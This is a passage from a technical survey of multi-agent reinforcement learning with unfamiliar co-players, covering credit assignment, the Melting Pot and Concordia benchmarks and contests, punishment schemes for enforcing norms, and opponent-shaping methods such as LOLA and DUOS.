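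The researchers conjecture that the joint critic still reduces variance on average, because it helps most with the actions that the agents take most often. A short calculation confirms this in a simple case, where the critic is exact and both versions estimate an action's return in the same way. Write Q(a) for the expected return of action a given everyone's history, and V for the joint critic's estimate. Subtracting V changes the variance for action a by

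Var[V] − 2Cov[Q(a), V]

If we weight each action by how often the agents take it, the values Q(a) average to V, so the covariances average to Var[V]. The average change is then −Var[V], so the average variance never increases. In the example, it falls from 0.204 to 0.151 when the insiders mostly pick 0, and from 0.151 to 0.147 when they mostly pick 1. Real critics are inexact, so the general conjecture remains open.

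In experiments with POAM and MAT-NAHT, the joint critic was never significantly worse than the ordinary one, and both algorithms learned the six-agent game much faster with it. In a hunting game where two agents must act together to catch a stag and lose points if one tries alone, the joint critic raised MAT-NAHT's score with all four types of outsider, and three of the differences were statistically significant. In 8v9, it raised POAM's score by between 0.5 and 1.0 points out of 20 with each of the five types, but made no significant difference to MAT-NAHT's. The test teammates again came from the same distribution as the training ones.

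A joint critic and POAM's decoders both need records of what the uncontrolled agents observe. These records are easy to collect in a simulator, where stand-ins play those agents, but would be much harder to get on a real road, since a rival manufacturer is unlikely to share its cars' camera feeds.

### Sharing out the credit

All the agents in these tasks receive the same reward, so a marine that hides behind its teammates gets as much as one that wins the battle. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit, averages each member's contribution across every order in which the members could join the team. Suppose robot A earns 1 point alone, robot B earns 3 alone, and together they earn 10. A adds 1 if it joins first and 7 if it joins second, so its share is 4. B adds 3 or 9, so its share is 6.

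Computing the Shapley value directly requires a value for every possible sub-team. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the value estimates to follow the rules that define the Shapley value. The agents' shares must add up to the team's value, and agents that contribute equally must get equal shares. If a game is a weighted sum of simpler games, each agent's share must be the same weighted sum of its shares in those games.

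To follow the first rule, the algorithm replaces the team reward R with a separate reward for each agent i:

Rᵢ = R − Σ_{j≠i} (Vⱼ(s) − γVⱼ(s′))

Here Vⱼ is the value estimate for agent j, and s and s′ are the states before and after the step. The sum is the part of the reward that the other agents' estimates already account for, and agent i gets the remainder. The algorithm also needs value estimates for the external agents, so it feeds each one's observations to the internal agents' value network, using the number of an internal agent that is not playing in that episode.

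Shapley Machine follows the rule about weighted sums by estimating value from a blend of forecasts over different numbers of steps. It uses one forecast length for each possible sub-team, which gives seven lengths for three agents and 31 for five. This is a modelling choice, and other lengths sometimes worked as well or better. Shapley Machine beat POAM in predator-prey, 5v6 and 3s5z, and matched it in 8v9 and 10v11.

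*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* extends the theory by splitting a team's value into two parts. "Internal cooperation" is the contribution of sub-teams that contain only controlled agents, and "external teamwork" is the contribution of sub-teams with at least one uncontrolled agent. In a team with two controlled agents and one uncontrolled agent, three of the seven sub-teams count toward internal cooperation and four toward external teamwork. Training that ignores external teamwork treats the environment as if all its agents were controlled.

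The researchers also tested a version without the rule that shares must add up, which they call a Banzhaf Machine after another way of measuring influence in a group. When they added each version to POAM, the full Shapley Machine did best in every task except 10v11 with teammates trained by familiar algorithms using new random seeds. With teammates trained by new algorithms, the Banzhaf Machine matched or beat it in most cases. A designer who tested only with new random seeds could therefore have chosen the version that does worse with new algorithms.

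The experiments are a weak test of the theory because the correction to each agent's reward had a weight of only 0.01. Each agent still learned almost entirely from the team reward, so its value estimate need not have been close to a true Shapley value. The forecast lengths also differed from the theory in the larger battles. Eight agents have 255 possible sub-teams and ten have 1,023 (the paper gives 127 and 511), but the battles last at most 120 and 150 steps, so the researchers used those limits as the forecast lengths instead.

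Training was also unstable in 8v9 and 10v11. Each agent's reward depends on the value estimates for all its teammates, and the researchers suspect that errors in these estimates build up as the team grows. Limiting how much the estimates could change in each update stabilized the version built on POAM, but not the one built on IPPO, which does not model its teammates.

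## Melting Pot: trained populations mixed with unfamiliar ones

Teammates in Hanabi, Overcooked and the StarCraft battles share a reward, but in most of Melting Pot, a collection of test games from DeepMind, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The designer also does not know what share of the population its own agents will make up, as with the carmaker's fleet.

Leibo and colleagues set three requirements for a trained population. Its members should do well in many situations where individuals depend on one another. They should cope with individuals they have never met, some of whom may be human. Finally, the group should still function if every member behaved the same way.

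### How a test is put together

A substrate is the map, objects and rules of a world, without its players. Formally, it is a Markov game for two to sixteen players, each of whom sees only the nearby part of the map. The internal agents are the ones under test, called the focal population, and the external agents are the other players, who come from the background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population. The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios.

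Designers may train their agents in a substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but never with the background population. The agents first encounter that population during the test, when they can no longer train.

If a scenario has m places for focal players, the score is their average reward:

score = (1/m) · Σ E[Rᵢ], summed over the focal players only

Here Rᵢ is player i's total reward in an episode. The background players' rewards do not count toward the result, but their policies affect it by creating the reduced game that the focal players face.

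Rewards differ greatly between games, so Leibo and colleagues rescale the scores in each scenario to run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. As reference points, they include an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" that trains directly in the test scenario. The exploiter is meant to show how high a score is achievable, though other agents sometimes beat it.

### One game in three modes

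In the Clean Up substrate, seven players earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow in an orchard next to a river that steadily fills with pollution. They grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. A player can clean the river, but has to leave the orchard to do it, so everyone would rather eat while somebody else cleans.

A scenario is in resident mode if focal players outnumber background players, and in visitor mode if background players outnumber focal ones. A few scenarios have equal numbers. Universalisation mode has no background players, and the tester draws one policy from the focal population and uses it for every player.

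The table gives scores in Clean Up, before rescaling, for two populations trained with the same algorithm, V-MPO. Each agent in one population trained to maximise its own reward, while agents in the other shared their rewards during training and so learned to maximise the group's average.

| Test | Trained for own reward | Trained for group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play: the seven agents that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 |
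| Visitor: three focal players join four that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Resident: three players that only eat join four focal players | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Resident: one player that cleans if somebody else does joins six focal players | 65.8 | 250.5 |
| Universalisation: seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |

The agents trained for their own reward never learned to keep the river clean, so among themselves they have no apples to eat. When they visit a population that does the cleaning, they earn 280.5, because eating is then the right choice. A designer who tested them only as visitors would think they were competent.

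The agents trained for group reward did better in every row, but their scores also depended heavily on the other players. With three free riders in the group, they had to do all the cleaning and share the apples with players who did none. They earned more with a single newcomer who was willing to help clean than they had among themselves.

Training with the outsiders in advance does not always help. The exploiters in the free-rider scenario had trained with the same free riders and still scored 0.0. Each exploiter maximised its own reward, so the insiders had the same free-rider problem with one another as with the outsiders.

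### Why no agent can have a fixed job

Specialisation probably explains the fall from 188.6 in self-play to 13.5 in universalisation. Leibo and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar fall in a chemistry game, where agents trained with the OPRE algorithm scored 237.9 in self-play and 1.5 in universalisation.

Suppose two of the seven agents in Clean Up have learned to clean and five have learned to eat. In training, each agent fills one place, so there are always two cleaners. In a test, the evaluator draws a policy independently for each focal place, so the same policy can fill several places. Seven draws produce exactly two cleaners only 32% of the time. In a scenario with four focal places, none of the focal agents is a cleaner 26% of the time. In universalisation mode, everyone eats in five cases out of seven and everyone cleans in the other two.

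Leibo and colleagues chose this rule to penalise populations that rely on particular members. The rule suits the carmaker, which cannot decide which of its cars will meet at a crossroads. Agents can still divide the work in a test, but only during the episode, by watching what the others are doing and taking whatever job is left.

The rule suits a warehouse operator less well if the operator always runs the same seven robots. That operator can permanently assign two of them to clean, so 188.6 is the more useful figure. Melting Pot cannot measure the kind of gain that insiders made in the one-bit game by dividing the roles, because it prevents the designer from assigning roles even when most of the players are internal. But the operator's arrangement fails as soon as a cleaner breaks down and an eater replaces it.

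### The 2021 baselines

Leibo and colleagues trained populations with three algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, for a billion steps per agent. On average V-MPO did best, then OPRE, then A3C. All the agents had recurrent memory, but they had trained only with one another, and many had learned conventions that did not work well with unfamiliar agents. In a game where players score by choosing the same colour as the player they meet, A3C agents earned 4.4 with one another. When one of them joined populations that had each settled on a single colour, it earned between 1.1 and 2.7, while exploiters earned between 3.2 and 3.7.

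The researchers also trained a "prosocial" version of each algorithm for group reward, except in purely competitive games. These versions usually scored lower than those trained for individual reward, which is surprising because so many of the games call for cooperation. In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents learned to do much better than agents acting at random.

One of the two reasons Leibo and colleagues offer is the difficulty of assigning credit, since an agent rewarded for its teammates' work may learn to do nothing. Results from the chemistry game fit this explanation. Prosocial OPRE agents scored 5.1 there in self-play, compared with 237.9 for ordinary OPRE agents, so they were failing even without unfamiliar agents.

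Prosocial agents meet only cooperators in training and never learn to protect themselves. In Stag Hunt, two players who both choose "stag" get 4 each, a player who chooses "stag" alone gets nothing, and a player who chooses "hare" always gets 2. Prosocial OPRE agents scored 41.6 among themselves, while ordinary ones scored 29.5. When visiting a population that nearly always chose "hare", the prosocial agents scored 2.4 and the ordinary agents 26.4.

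The scoring rule also contributes to prosocial agents' low scores. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a focal player visits seven players that always cooperate. Defecting against them yields a reward of 4 per encounter, and cooperating yields 3. Whoever gets the lower reward in an encounter also leaves the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps, so a defector keeps playing while its partners sit out. Ordinary OPRE agents scored 28.2 and prosocial ones 5.5. The prosocial agents scored low because they did not exploit the other players, not because they were exploited themselves.

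### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so players in the same game can have different abilities or tastes. Designers train agents for each role, but the game defines the roles, and a designer still cannot decide which focal player will clean the river.

The ranking of the algorithms reversed, with A3C, now renamed ACB, first and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is that they gave ACB a component that adjusts for the size of the rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021. The 2021 ranking is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm performs best with unfamiliar agents. The result for group reward was more consistent with 2021. Prosocial agents again scored lower overall, but they did best in Clean Up and in several other games with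 a strong conflict between individual and group interests, including Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.

Rescaled scores can also mislead. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate. In some cooking scenarios, the random agent did better than all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the skilled background cooks.

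Some researchers use Melting Pot's games without the unfamiliar players. *CoDreamer* (2024) tests agents that communicate as they learn, but only in the original substrates, not in the test scenarios. Every agent in these experiments is internal, so good results don't show how well the agents would do with unfamiliar players.

### A contest won by hand-written rules

In 2023 DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation, sponsored a public contest that used four of the substrates. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest drew more than 100 teams. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios. The 23 teams that reached the final evaluation were tested on 51 scenarios whose background agents they could not inspect, and eight teams beat the best published baseline.

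The winning entry used a separate set of hand-written rules for each game and no learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules for Clean Up. All the focal agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line become eaters. A cleaner switches to eating if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen enough other players in the water (two for one of the cleaners, three for the other). It goes back to cleaning if it finds no apples for three steps.

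With these rules, the designers could fix in advance a procedure for sharing out the work in this game, even though the ban on fixed jobs kept them from fixing who would do what. Every agent can run the same program, because its place in the line determines its job. The rules also adjust to unfamiliar players. Among players that mostly clean, the two cleaners soon see a crowd in the water and leave to eat, while among free riders they stay.

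Trivedi and colleagues attribute the win to the games being simple enough that the designers could watch their agents play and improve the agents' rules bit by bit. They also think the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones. Twelve of the 51 final scenarios had already been used in a ten-day practice round, in which teams saw their scores and could revise their agents. The top two teams did very well in a few of the games and badly in others, so their overall scores are not evidence of general skill with unfamiliar agents.

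### What happened to the background players

In the game Territory: Rooms, nine players earn rewards from the walls they claim and can permanently remove one another. The winning agents began each episode with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from their claiming beam. If a neighbour did not perform the same sequence, they treated it as an outsider and, if it was within reach, tried to eliminate it and take over its walls. The sequence was a convention, like the signals in Hanabi, but the agents used it to decide whom to attack.

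Videos from the contest show two focal agents killing the only background player they meet and then peacefully dividing the territory. Suppose three players would each earn 30 points by sharing a territory, but the two focal players remove the background player in a fight that destroys walls worth 12 points. The focal score rises from 30 to 39 because the remaining points are split two ways, while the total for all three players falls from 90 to 78.

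Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal scores often left the background players with low ones. The problem was worst among the hand-written entries. The organisers had assumed that entrants would use reinforcement learning and that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players. For future contests, they recommend ranking teams game by game and using several measures of social welfare.

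*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results using labels for the social skills each scenario was supposed to require. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required none of these skills, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to be better cooperators. These findings depend on how well the labels describe the scenarios, and the paper says the labels need improvement. However, the findings agree with what the videos show.

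Agapiou and colleagues point out that the simplest remedy, counting everyone's rewards, cannot work across the whole collection because the total is always zero in purely competitive games. Both Melting Pot papers instead propose the background players' average reward as a secondary measure. Leibo and colleagues tried it in 2021, leaving out competitive games and scenarios with few background players. Prosocial training usually lowered the trained agents' own scores, but background players generally earned more when they met prosocial agents. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play.

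They also measured how evenly the background players' rewards were spread:

Q = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n · Σᵢ rᵢ)

Here n is the number of background players and rᵢ is player i's reward, with negative rewards counted as zero. Q is 1 if all background players earn the same and 1/n if one of them earns everything. The paper gives 0 for the second case, but Q only approaches 0 as n grows. Prosocial agents usually did not lower Q either. In a game based on Chicken, they greatly raised the background players' average reward but made their rewards slightly less equal, probably because only some background players found a prosocial partner to exploit.

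Whether low background rewards are a fault depends on the application. Nobody expects a program that plays capture the flag to look after the other team. But if a carmaker's cars saved time by forcing other drivers to brake, they would get an excellent focal score, even though a regulator would want to know about the effect on those drivers.

### Who builds the strangers?

The benchmark's designers made the background players. They decided how a player should behave, then trained it with a special reward for behaving that way. For more complicated behavior, they trained several simple skills and joined them with a short script, such as "clean only while others are cleaning". Finally, they ran 10 to 30 episodes to check that the player behaved as intended.

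Melting Pot could test for abilities that no trained agent yet had. In one harvesting game, two players have to trust each other to guard the two entrances to a room full of apples and not to eat the apples too fast. The designers could not train agents to trust, so they penalised some players for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each of these players then guarded and ate from only one side. A focal agent could treat such a player as a trustworthy partner, although the player was just avoiding the line.

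The drawback is that the outsiders include only the kinds their designers thought of. Each contest game had a handful of recognisable types, such as free riders, altruists and players that retaliate after one, two or three betrayals, so entrants could write rules for each. None of the background players had learned the winning team's opening sequence in Territory: Rooms, but a rival company's agent could have copied it and passed as an insider. Neither the baselines nor the contest included people, although the second of the three requirements mentions them.

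### The Concordia contest

A follow-up contest in 2024 replaced the small game worlds with stories told in text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the five substrates, in which friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play a series of games such as Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent describes its intended action in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens next.

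All entrants had to use the same language model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They wrote only the scaffolding, the code that stores the model's memories and writes its prompts. The contest kept the resident and visitor modes. To avoid rewarding agents for hurting others, the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding an outcome that also benefited others. In the strike, for example, wages rise for everyone if enough workers join, but each worker is tempted to keep working and collect the day's pay.

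Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, which played in 14 new scenarios. Their average score was 0.426 (0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest). Only five entries did clearly better than a simple baseline, the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several entrants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. The agents used Gemma 2, a small model even in 2024, so the average is a poor guide to what current models can do.

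In the main evaluation, the organisers wrote the unfamiliar background agents. In the final round, the five best entries and the rational agent played with one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise comparisons of results. Only the order can be compared between columns, because the second set of ratings is relative to a smaller field.

| Agent | Main evaluation | Final round |
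|---|---|---|
| in2ai | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffy | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that came first with the organisers' background agents came last with the other teams' agents, and the entry that had placed fourth won. Some of this may be chance, because the top five were within 26 points of one another in the main evaluation and combining the same results in other ways changed their order. The in2ai agent's fall below a baseline it had led by 111 points is harder to attribute to chance. Smith and colleagues also recalculated the final round with three voting methods, all of which gave the same top three as the Elo ratings.

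This is only one tournament with six agents, but it suggests that agents that do well with unfamiliar agents built by the benchmark's designers may not do well with those built by others. The finalists were also more alike than agents from separate companies might be, since they all ran on the same model and differed only in their scaffolding.

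## A shared warehouse: using controlled agents to influence the others

Agents in Melting Pot had to cope with whatever their co-players did. In 1996, Brafman and Tennenholtz asked whether a designer could use internal agents to change what the external ones do.

They describe a designer who runs a warehouse where robots from several companies collect equipment. The designer sets traffic rules and requires every robot to put tools back where they belong. This works well until a new company, under pressure to improve its results, programs its robot to ignore the rules. The robot saves time by not returning tools, and other robots then fail at their own tasks.

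Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest programming some of the internal robots to punish rule-breakers, and telling everyone so in advance. If the threat is strong enough, a company that wants the most from its robot will have it follow the rules, and the punishers will never need to act.

### How many punishers the warehouse needs

In their model, robots meet in random pairs, and each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each table cell is the payoff for the robot named on the left.

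| | Other robot follows the rules | Other robot breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the rules** | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| **Breaks the rules** | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

Two robots that follow the rules earn 4 between them, the highest possible total. But each could earn more by breaking the rules, whatever the other does. A cheat that meets a rule-follower earns 10 instead of 2, a gain of 8. A punisher breaks the rules whenever it meets a known cheat, so the cheat earns −5 instead of 2, a loss of 7. If there are p punishers and c robots that merely follow the rules, cheating does not pay when

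7p > 8c, or p/c > 8/7

This assumes that cheats gain nothing on average when they meet one another. If 80 of the 150 punishers and followers were punishers, a cheat would break even, so the warehouse needs at least 81. Only the designer's own robots can be relied on to punish, so in this game the designer has to supply more than half of the robots that a cheat might meet.

A harsher punishment would reduce that number. If meeting a punisher cost a cheat 16 instead of 7, slightly more than one punisher for every two followers would be enough. To find the harshest punishment, Brafman and Tennenholtz ignore the punisher's real payoff and imagine that it earns whatever the cheat loses. The result is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss:

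| Punisher's payoff in the imagined game | Cheat follows the rules | Cheat breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Punisher follows the rules** | −2 | −10 |
| **Punisher breaks the rules** | 10 | 5 |

The punisher guarantees itself at least 5 by breaking the rules, so the cheat can get no more than −5. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the strategy with the best guarantee in this imagined game is always the harshest punishment in the original game. That strategy may have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

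The choice of rules also matters. Suppose two robots that follow the rules earn 0 each instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. Their total is then the same as when one robot gives way and loses 10 while the other gains 10. A rule that tells one robot to give way is fair on average if each robot is equally likely to get either role. It also leaves less to gain by cheating, because the favoured robot already earns 10 and the other can only improve from −10 to −5. Under the paper's formula, punishers must make up more than two-thirds of the other robots if the rule tells both to cooperate, but only more than one-third if it tells one to give way.

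### What the threat depends on

The calculation assumes that the other companies maximise their expected payoff and know about the threat. Punishers must see or hear about what happens in other robots' meetings, and they must never break down. The calculation also assumes that cheats act alone and that every robot is equally likely to meet any other. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a team of cheats, or a less symmetrical warehouse, would need a different analysis.

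Detection can easily be the weak point. If punishers recognise a cheat 80% of the time and otherwise treat it as an ordinary robot, they must make up more than two-thirds of the other robots to deter cheating, up from 53% with perfect detection. If they recognise fewer than 53% of cheats, a robot benefits from cheating even when every other robot is a punisher.

The threat must also be believable. In this game it is, because a punisher that meets a known cheat earns −5 by breaking the rules and −10 by following them. In other games, a punisher may earn less by punishing a cheat than by putting up with it. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore make the punishment a permanent part of the robot's program, so that the robot cannot back down.

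### Teaching a robot that learns

A robot that learns by trial and error may know nothing about the threat. In their second study, Brafman and Tennenholtz consider an internal "teacher" that plays the same game repeatedly with an external "student". The teacher knows the payoffs and sees what the student does. The student learns from its own rewards.

Teaching is easy if the teacher has an action that makes the desired behavior the most rewarding one for the student, because the teacher can keep choosing that action. It is hopeless if the student's best reward for the desired behavior is lower than its worst reward for the alternative. For example, a student that earns 5 or 6 for the wrong action and 3 or −2 for the right one will learn the wrong one whatever the teacher does. The prisoner's dilemma is a hard case between these two. Defecting always earns the student more in the current round,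 but the teacher can make cooperating more rewarding overall. In the experiments, each player earned 10 if both cooperated and −6 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 13 and the other earned −13.

If the teacher knows the student's learning rule, it can treat teaching as a Markov decision process whose state s is the student's internal state. Write ρ(a | s) for the probability that the student chooses action a, and τ(s, a, t) for the student's new state after the teacher chooses action t. The transition probabilities are

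P(s′ | s, t) = Σₐ ρ(a | s) · 1[τ(s, a, t) = s′]

where the last factor is 1 if the student ends up in state s′ and 0 otherwise. The teacher's reward in each state is the probability that the student cooperates. This is the reduced game again, with the outsider's memory added to the state. Its best policy also shows the most that any teacher could influence that student.

The simpler of the two students kept one number for each action, q(cooperate) and q(defect). After choosing an action and receiving a reward R, it updated that action's number:

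q ← 0.9q + 0.1R

It was more likely to choose the action with the higher number, but how much more likely depended on a setting called the temperature, T:

P(cooperate) = exp(q(cooperate)/T) / [exp(q(cooperate)/T) + exp(q(defect)/T)]

Suppose both numbers start at 0, and the student defects once and earns 13, which raises q(defect) to 1.3. At a temperature of 1, the student now has a 21% chance of cooperating next time. At a temperature of 75, it is still almost equally likely to cooperate or defect.

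### Four ways to teach

Brafman and Tennenholtz divided the possible pairs of q-values into about 40,000 states and computed a near-optimal teaching policy. At temperatures of 1 or below, this teacher got the simple student to cooperate nearly all the time. At higher temperatures the student became less predictable, so the teacher could not reliably reward cooperation and punish defection. A teacher that was a copy of the student did worse at every temperature, with cooperation rates approaching 80% at low temperatures.

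Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, did poorly with the simple student because it punished defection a round too late. Suppose the student defects and earns 13 while the teacher cooperates. The teacher defects in the next round, but by then the student may be cooperating again. If so, the student loses 13 and lowers its estimate of cooperation's value, the opposite of the intended effect. A more patient version, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, usually did better but was still disappointing.

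Tit-for-tat worked much better with the other student, a Q-learner that remembered the last round and took future rewards into account. This student kept a number q(s, a) for each action after each possible outcome of the previous round, and updated it by

q(s, a) ← 0.9q(s, a) + 0.1[R + 0.9V(s′)]

where V(s′) is its estimate of the best it can do from the next state. Playing with tit-for-tat, a student that always cooperates earns a discounted total of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it earns 13 − 0.9 × 13 + 0.81 × 100 = 82.3. Once it has learned these values, it will cooperate more than 99% of the time at a temperature of 3. The experiments likewise found cooperation rates of almost 100% at temperatures above 3.

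Tit-for-tat was a worse teacher than another Q-learner at very low temperatures, and also in runs where the temperature started at 75 and fell below 1 within 48 rounds. The student needs to experiment enough to discover that cooperation brings more reward in the long run.

Brafman and Tennenholtz also derived a rough test of whether tit-for-tat will work. Let the student earn a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Assuming that it starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect and looks only one round ahead, they calculate

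D = a + b + γ(a + c) − c − d − γ(b + d)

In their tests with various payoffs and discount factors, cooperation rates were nearly always below 20% when D was negative, and mostly above 65% when D was above 8. Values of D between 0 and 8 did not predict the cooperation rate well. For the payoffs above, D is 27.8 with a discount factor of 0.9, but −10 if the student ignores future rewards.

They could not compute the best policy for teaching the Q-learner. The simple student had two q-values, so its 40,000 states allow about 200 levels for each. The Q-learner had eight q-values, one for each of two actions after each of four outcomes, which raised the number of states to about 10¹⁸. The simple student's problem had already taken 12 hours on a workstation of the time.

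### Opponent shaping

Later researchers studied the same problem under the name opponent shaping, which means choosing an agent's behavior partly for its effect on what another agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, which avoids listing the other agent's states by calculating the direction of that agent's next update.

Suppose θ¹ and θ² are the adjustable numbers in the insider's and outsider's policies, and V¹ and V² are their expected returns. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats its co-player as fixed and changes its own policy in whatever direction increases its return fastest. LOLA instead tries to increase the insider's return after the outsider's next naive update:

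V¹(θ¹, θ² + η∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²))

where η is the size of the outsider's step and ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ². For small steps, this adds a second term to the insider's usual slope:

∇₁V¹ + η(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

The added term combines how much the insider gains when the outsider changes with how far the insider can steer that change.

Suppose another company's robot can help an internal robot carry boxes. Each unit of help, y, is worth 4 to the insider and costs the outsider 1. The insider sets a payment level, x, and pays the outsider 3x per unit, so the insider's return is (4 − 3x)y and the outsider's is (3x − 1)y. If x is 0.3 and y is 0.1, the outsider loses slightly by helping, so it learns to help less. A naive insider would reduce the payment, because the slope of its return with respect to x is −3y = −0.3. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, LOLA adds 0.1 × (4 − 0.9) × 3 = 0.93, which makes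 the slope 0.63. The insider therefore raises the payment, and the outsider can learn to help.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents had mostly learned tit-for-tat without being programmed to.

LOLA needs the outsider's parameters or a model fitted to the outsider's observed actions, which is less reliable. In a game where agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour, LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time with access to each other's parameters and 60% without. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other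 without being shaped in return. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that in some games LOLA settles on outcomes bad for both players.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a method for training an agent to shape others without seeing their policies or parameters when deployed. DUOS trains a network to decide how the agent should change its policy after each match, based only on the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its matches. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4%. When the DUOS agent used its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1%. The agent therefore had to change its behavior over time to produce the cooperation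 it exploited.

The DUOS agent reached 99.8% mutual cooperation with a copy of itself in the final rounds, and agents from different training runs did about as well together. But during training, each copy received credit for the pair's average reward, which directly encouraged cooperation. We can therefore infer little from that result about what would happen with another company's agent.

Matches between different shaping methods are more informative. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. A driver that swerves while the other goes straight earns 1, but both earn 0 if they crash. The agents trained by two earlier methods, SHAPER and M-FOS, went straight, and the DUOS agent did not swerve either, so they mostly crashed. The DUOS agent's update rule was trained on the prisoner's dilemma, and a rule trained on Chicken scored higher in a tournament without SHAPER. Even so, an agent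 that has learned to exploit naive learners may do badly with an outsider that has learned to do the same.

### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn to shape one another without a special method such as LOLA. Their agents were recurrent networks playing a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and its partner lost 1.

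Each agent played half of its training games with another learning agent and half with a partner that followed a simple fixed policy. Each fixed policy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with one another under two training algorithms, the standard algorithm A2C and a new one that predicts how the game will continue.

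In one control experiment, the researchers removed the fixed partners. In another, they kept the fixed partners but told each agent who its partner was. The agents learned to defect in both experiments. To learn to cooperate, they therefore needed both varied partners and a reason to work out from the game itself who they were playing with.

To explain this, the researchers first trained an agent only with fixed partners. It learned to recognise a partner's policy and switch to a best response within a game, using its memory and no further training. They then froze this agent and trained a new one to play with it. The new agent learned extortion, cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner while taking a larger share of the reward.

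For example, suppose an extorting agent always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always cooperates earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 per round in the long run, and one that always defects earns 0. The partner does best by always cooperating, and the extorting agent then earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 per round.

Finally, the researchers trained two extorting agents with each other. By trying to extort each other, the agents pushed each other toward cooperation within a game, and training then reinforced the change. In the original mixed training, every learning agent was adapting to its partner and learning to exploit its partner's adaptation, so the same process could happen from the start.

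This explanation fits the controls well. An agent that already knows its partner's identity has less reason to adapt during the game, and it cannot be shaped if it does not adapt. But the A2C agents that began as extorters were unstable, and some went back to mutual defection. The study also used small networks and only one game, and the agents that cooperated had trained together. These agents also tended to defect once they had identified a fixed partner whose strategy was not similar to tit-for-tat.

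Extortion does not always produce cooperation from other kinds of agent. *SODE* (2026) tested language models against extortionate and generous opponents. Reasoning models facing extortion ended up close to mutual defection. Results varied more among models without reasoning training, and Llama tended to cooperate more under extortion than under generosity.

### When does influence help the outsider?

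In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to shape how other copies learned. The shaper updated its policy only after its partner had updated several times, so its training rewarded it for effects on what the partner learned. The table gives average rewards per round from this study and from Foerster and colleagues. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

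| Study and game | Outsider without a shaper | Outsider with a shaper | Shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues: prisoner's dilemma | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues: prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.96 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues: Chicken | 2.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
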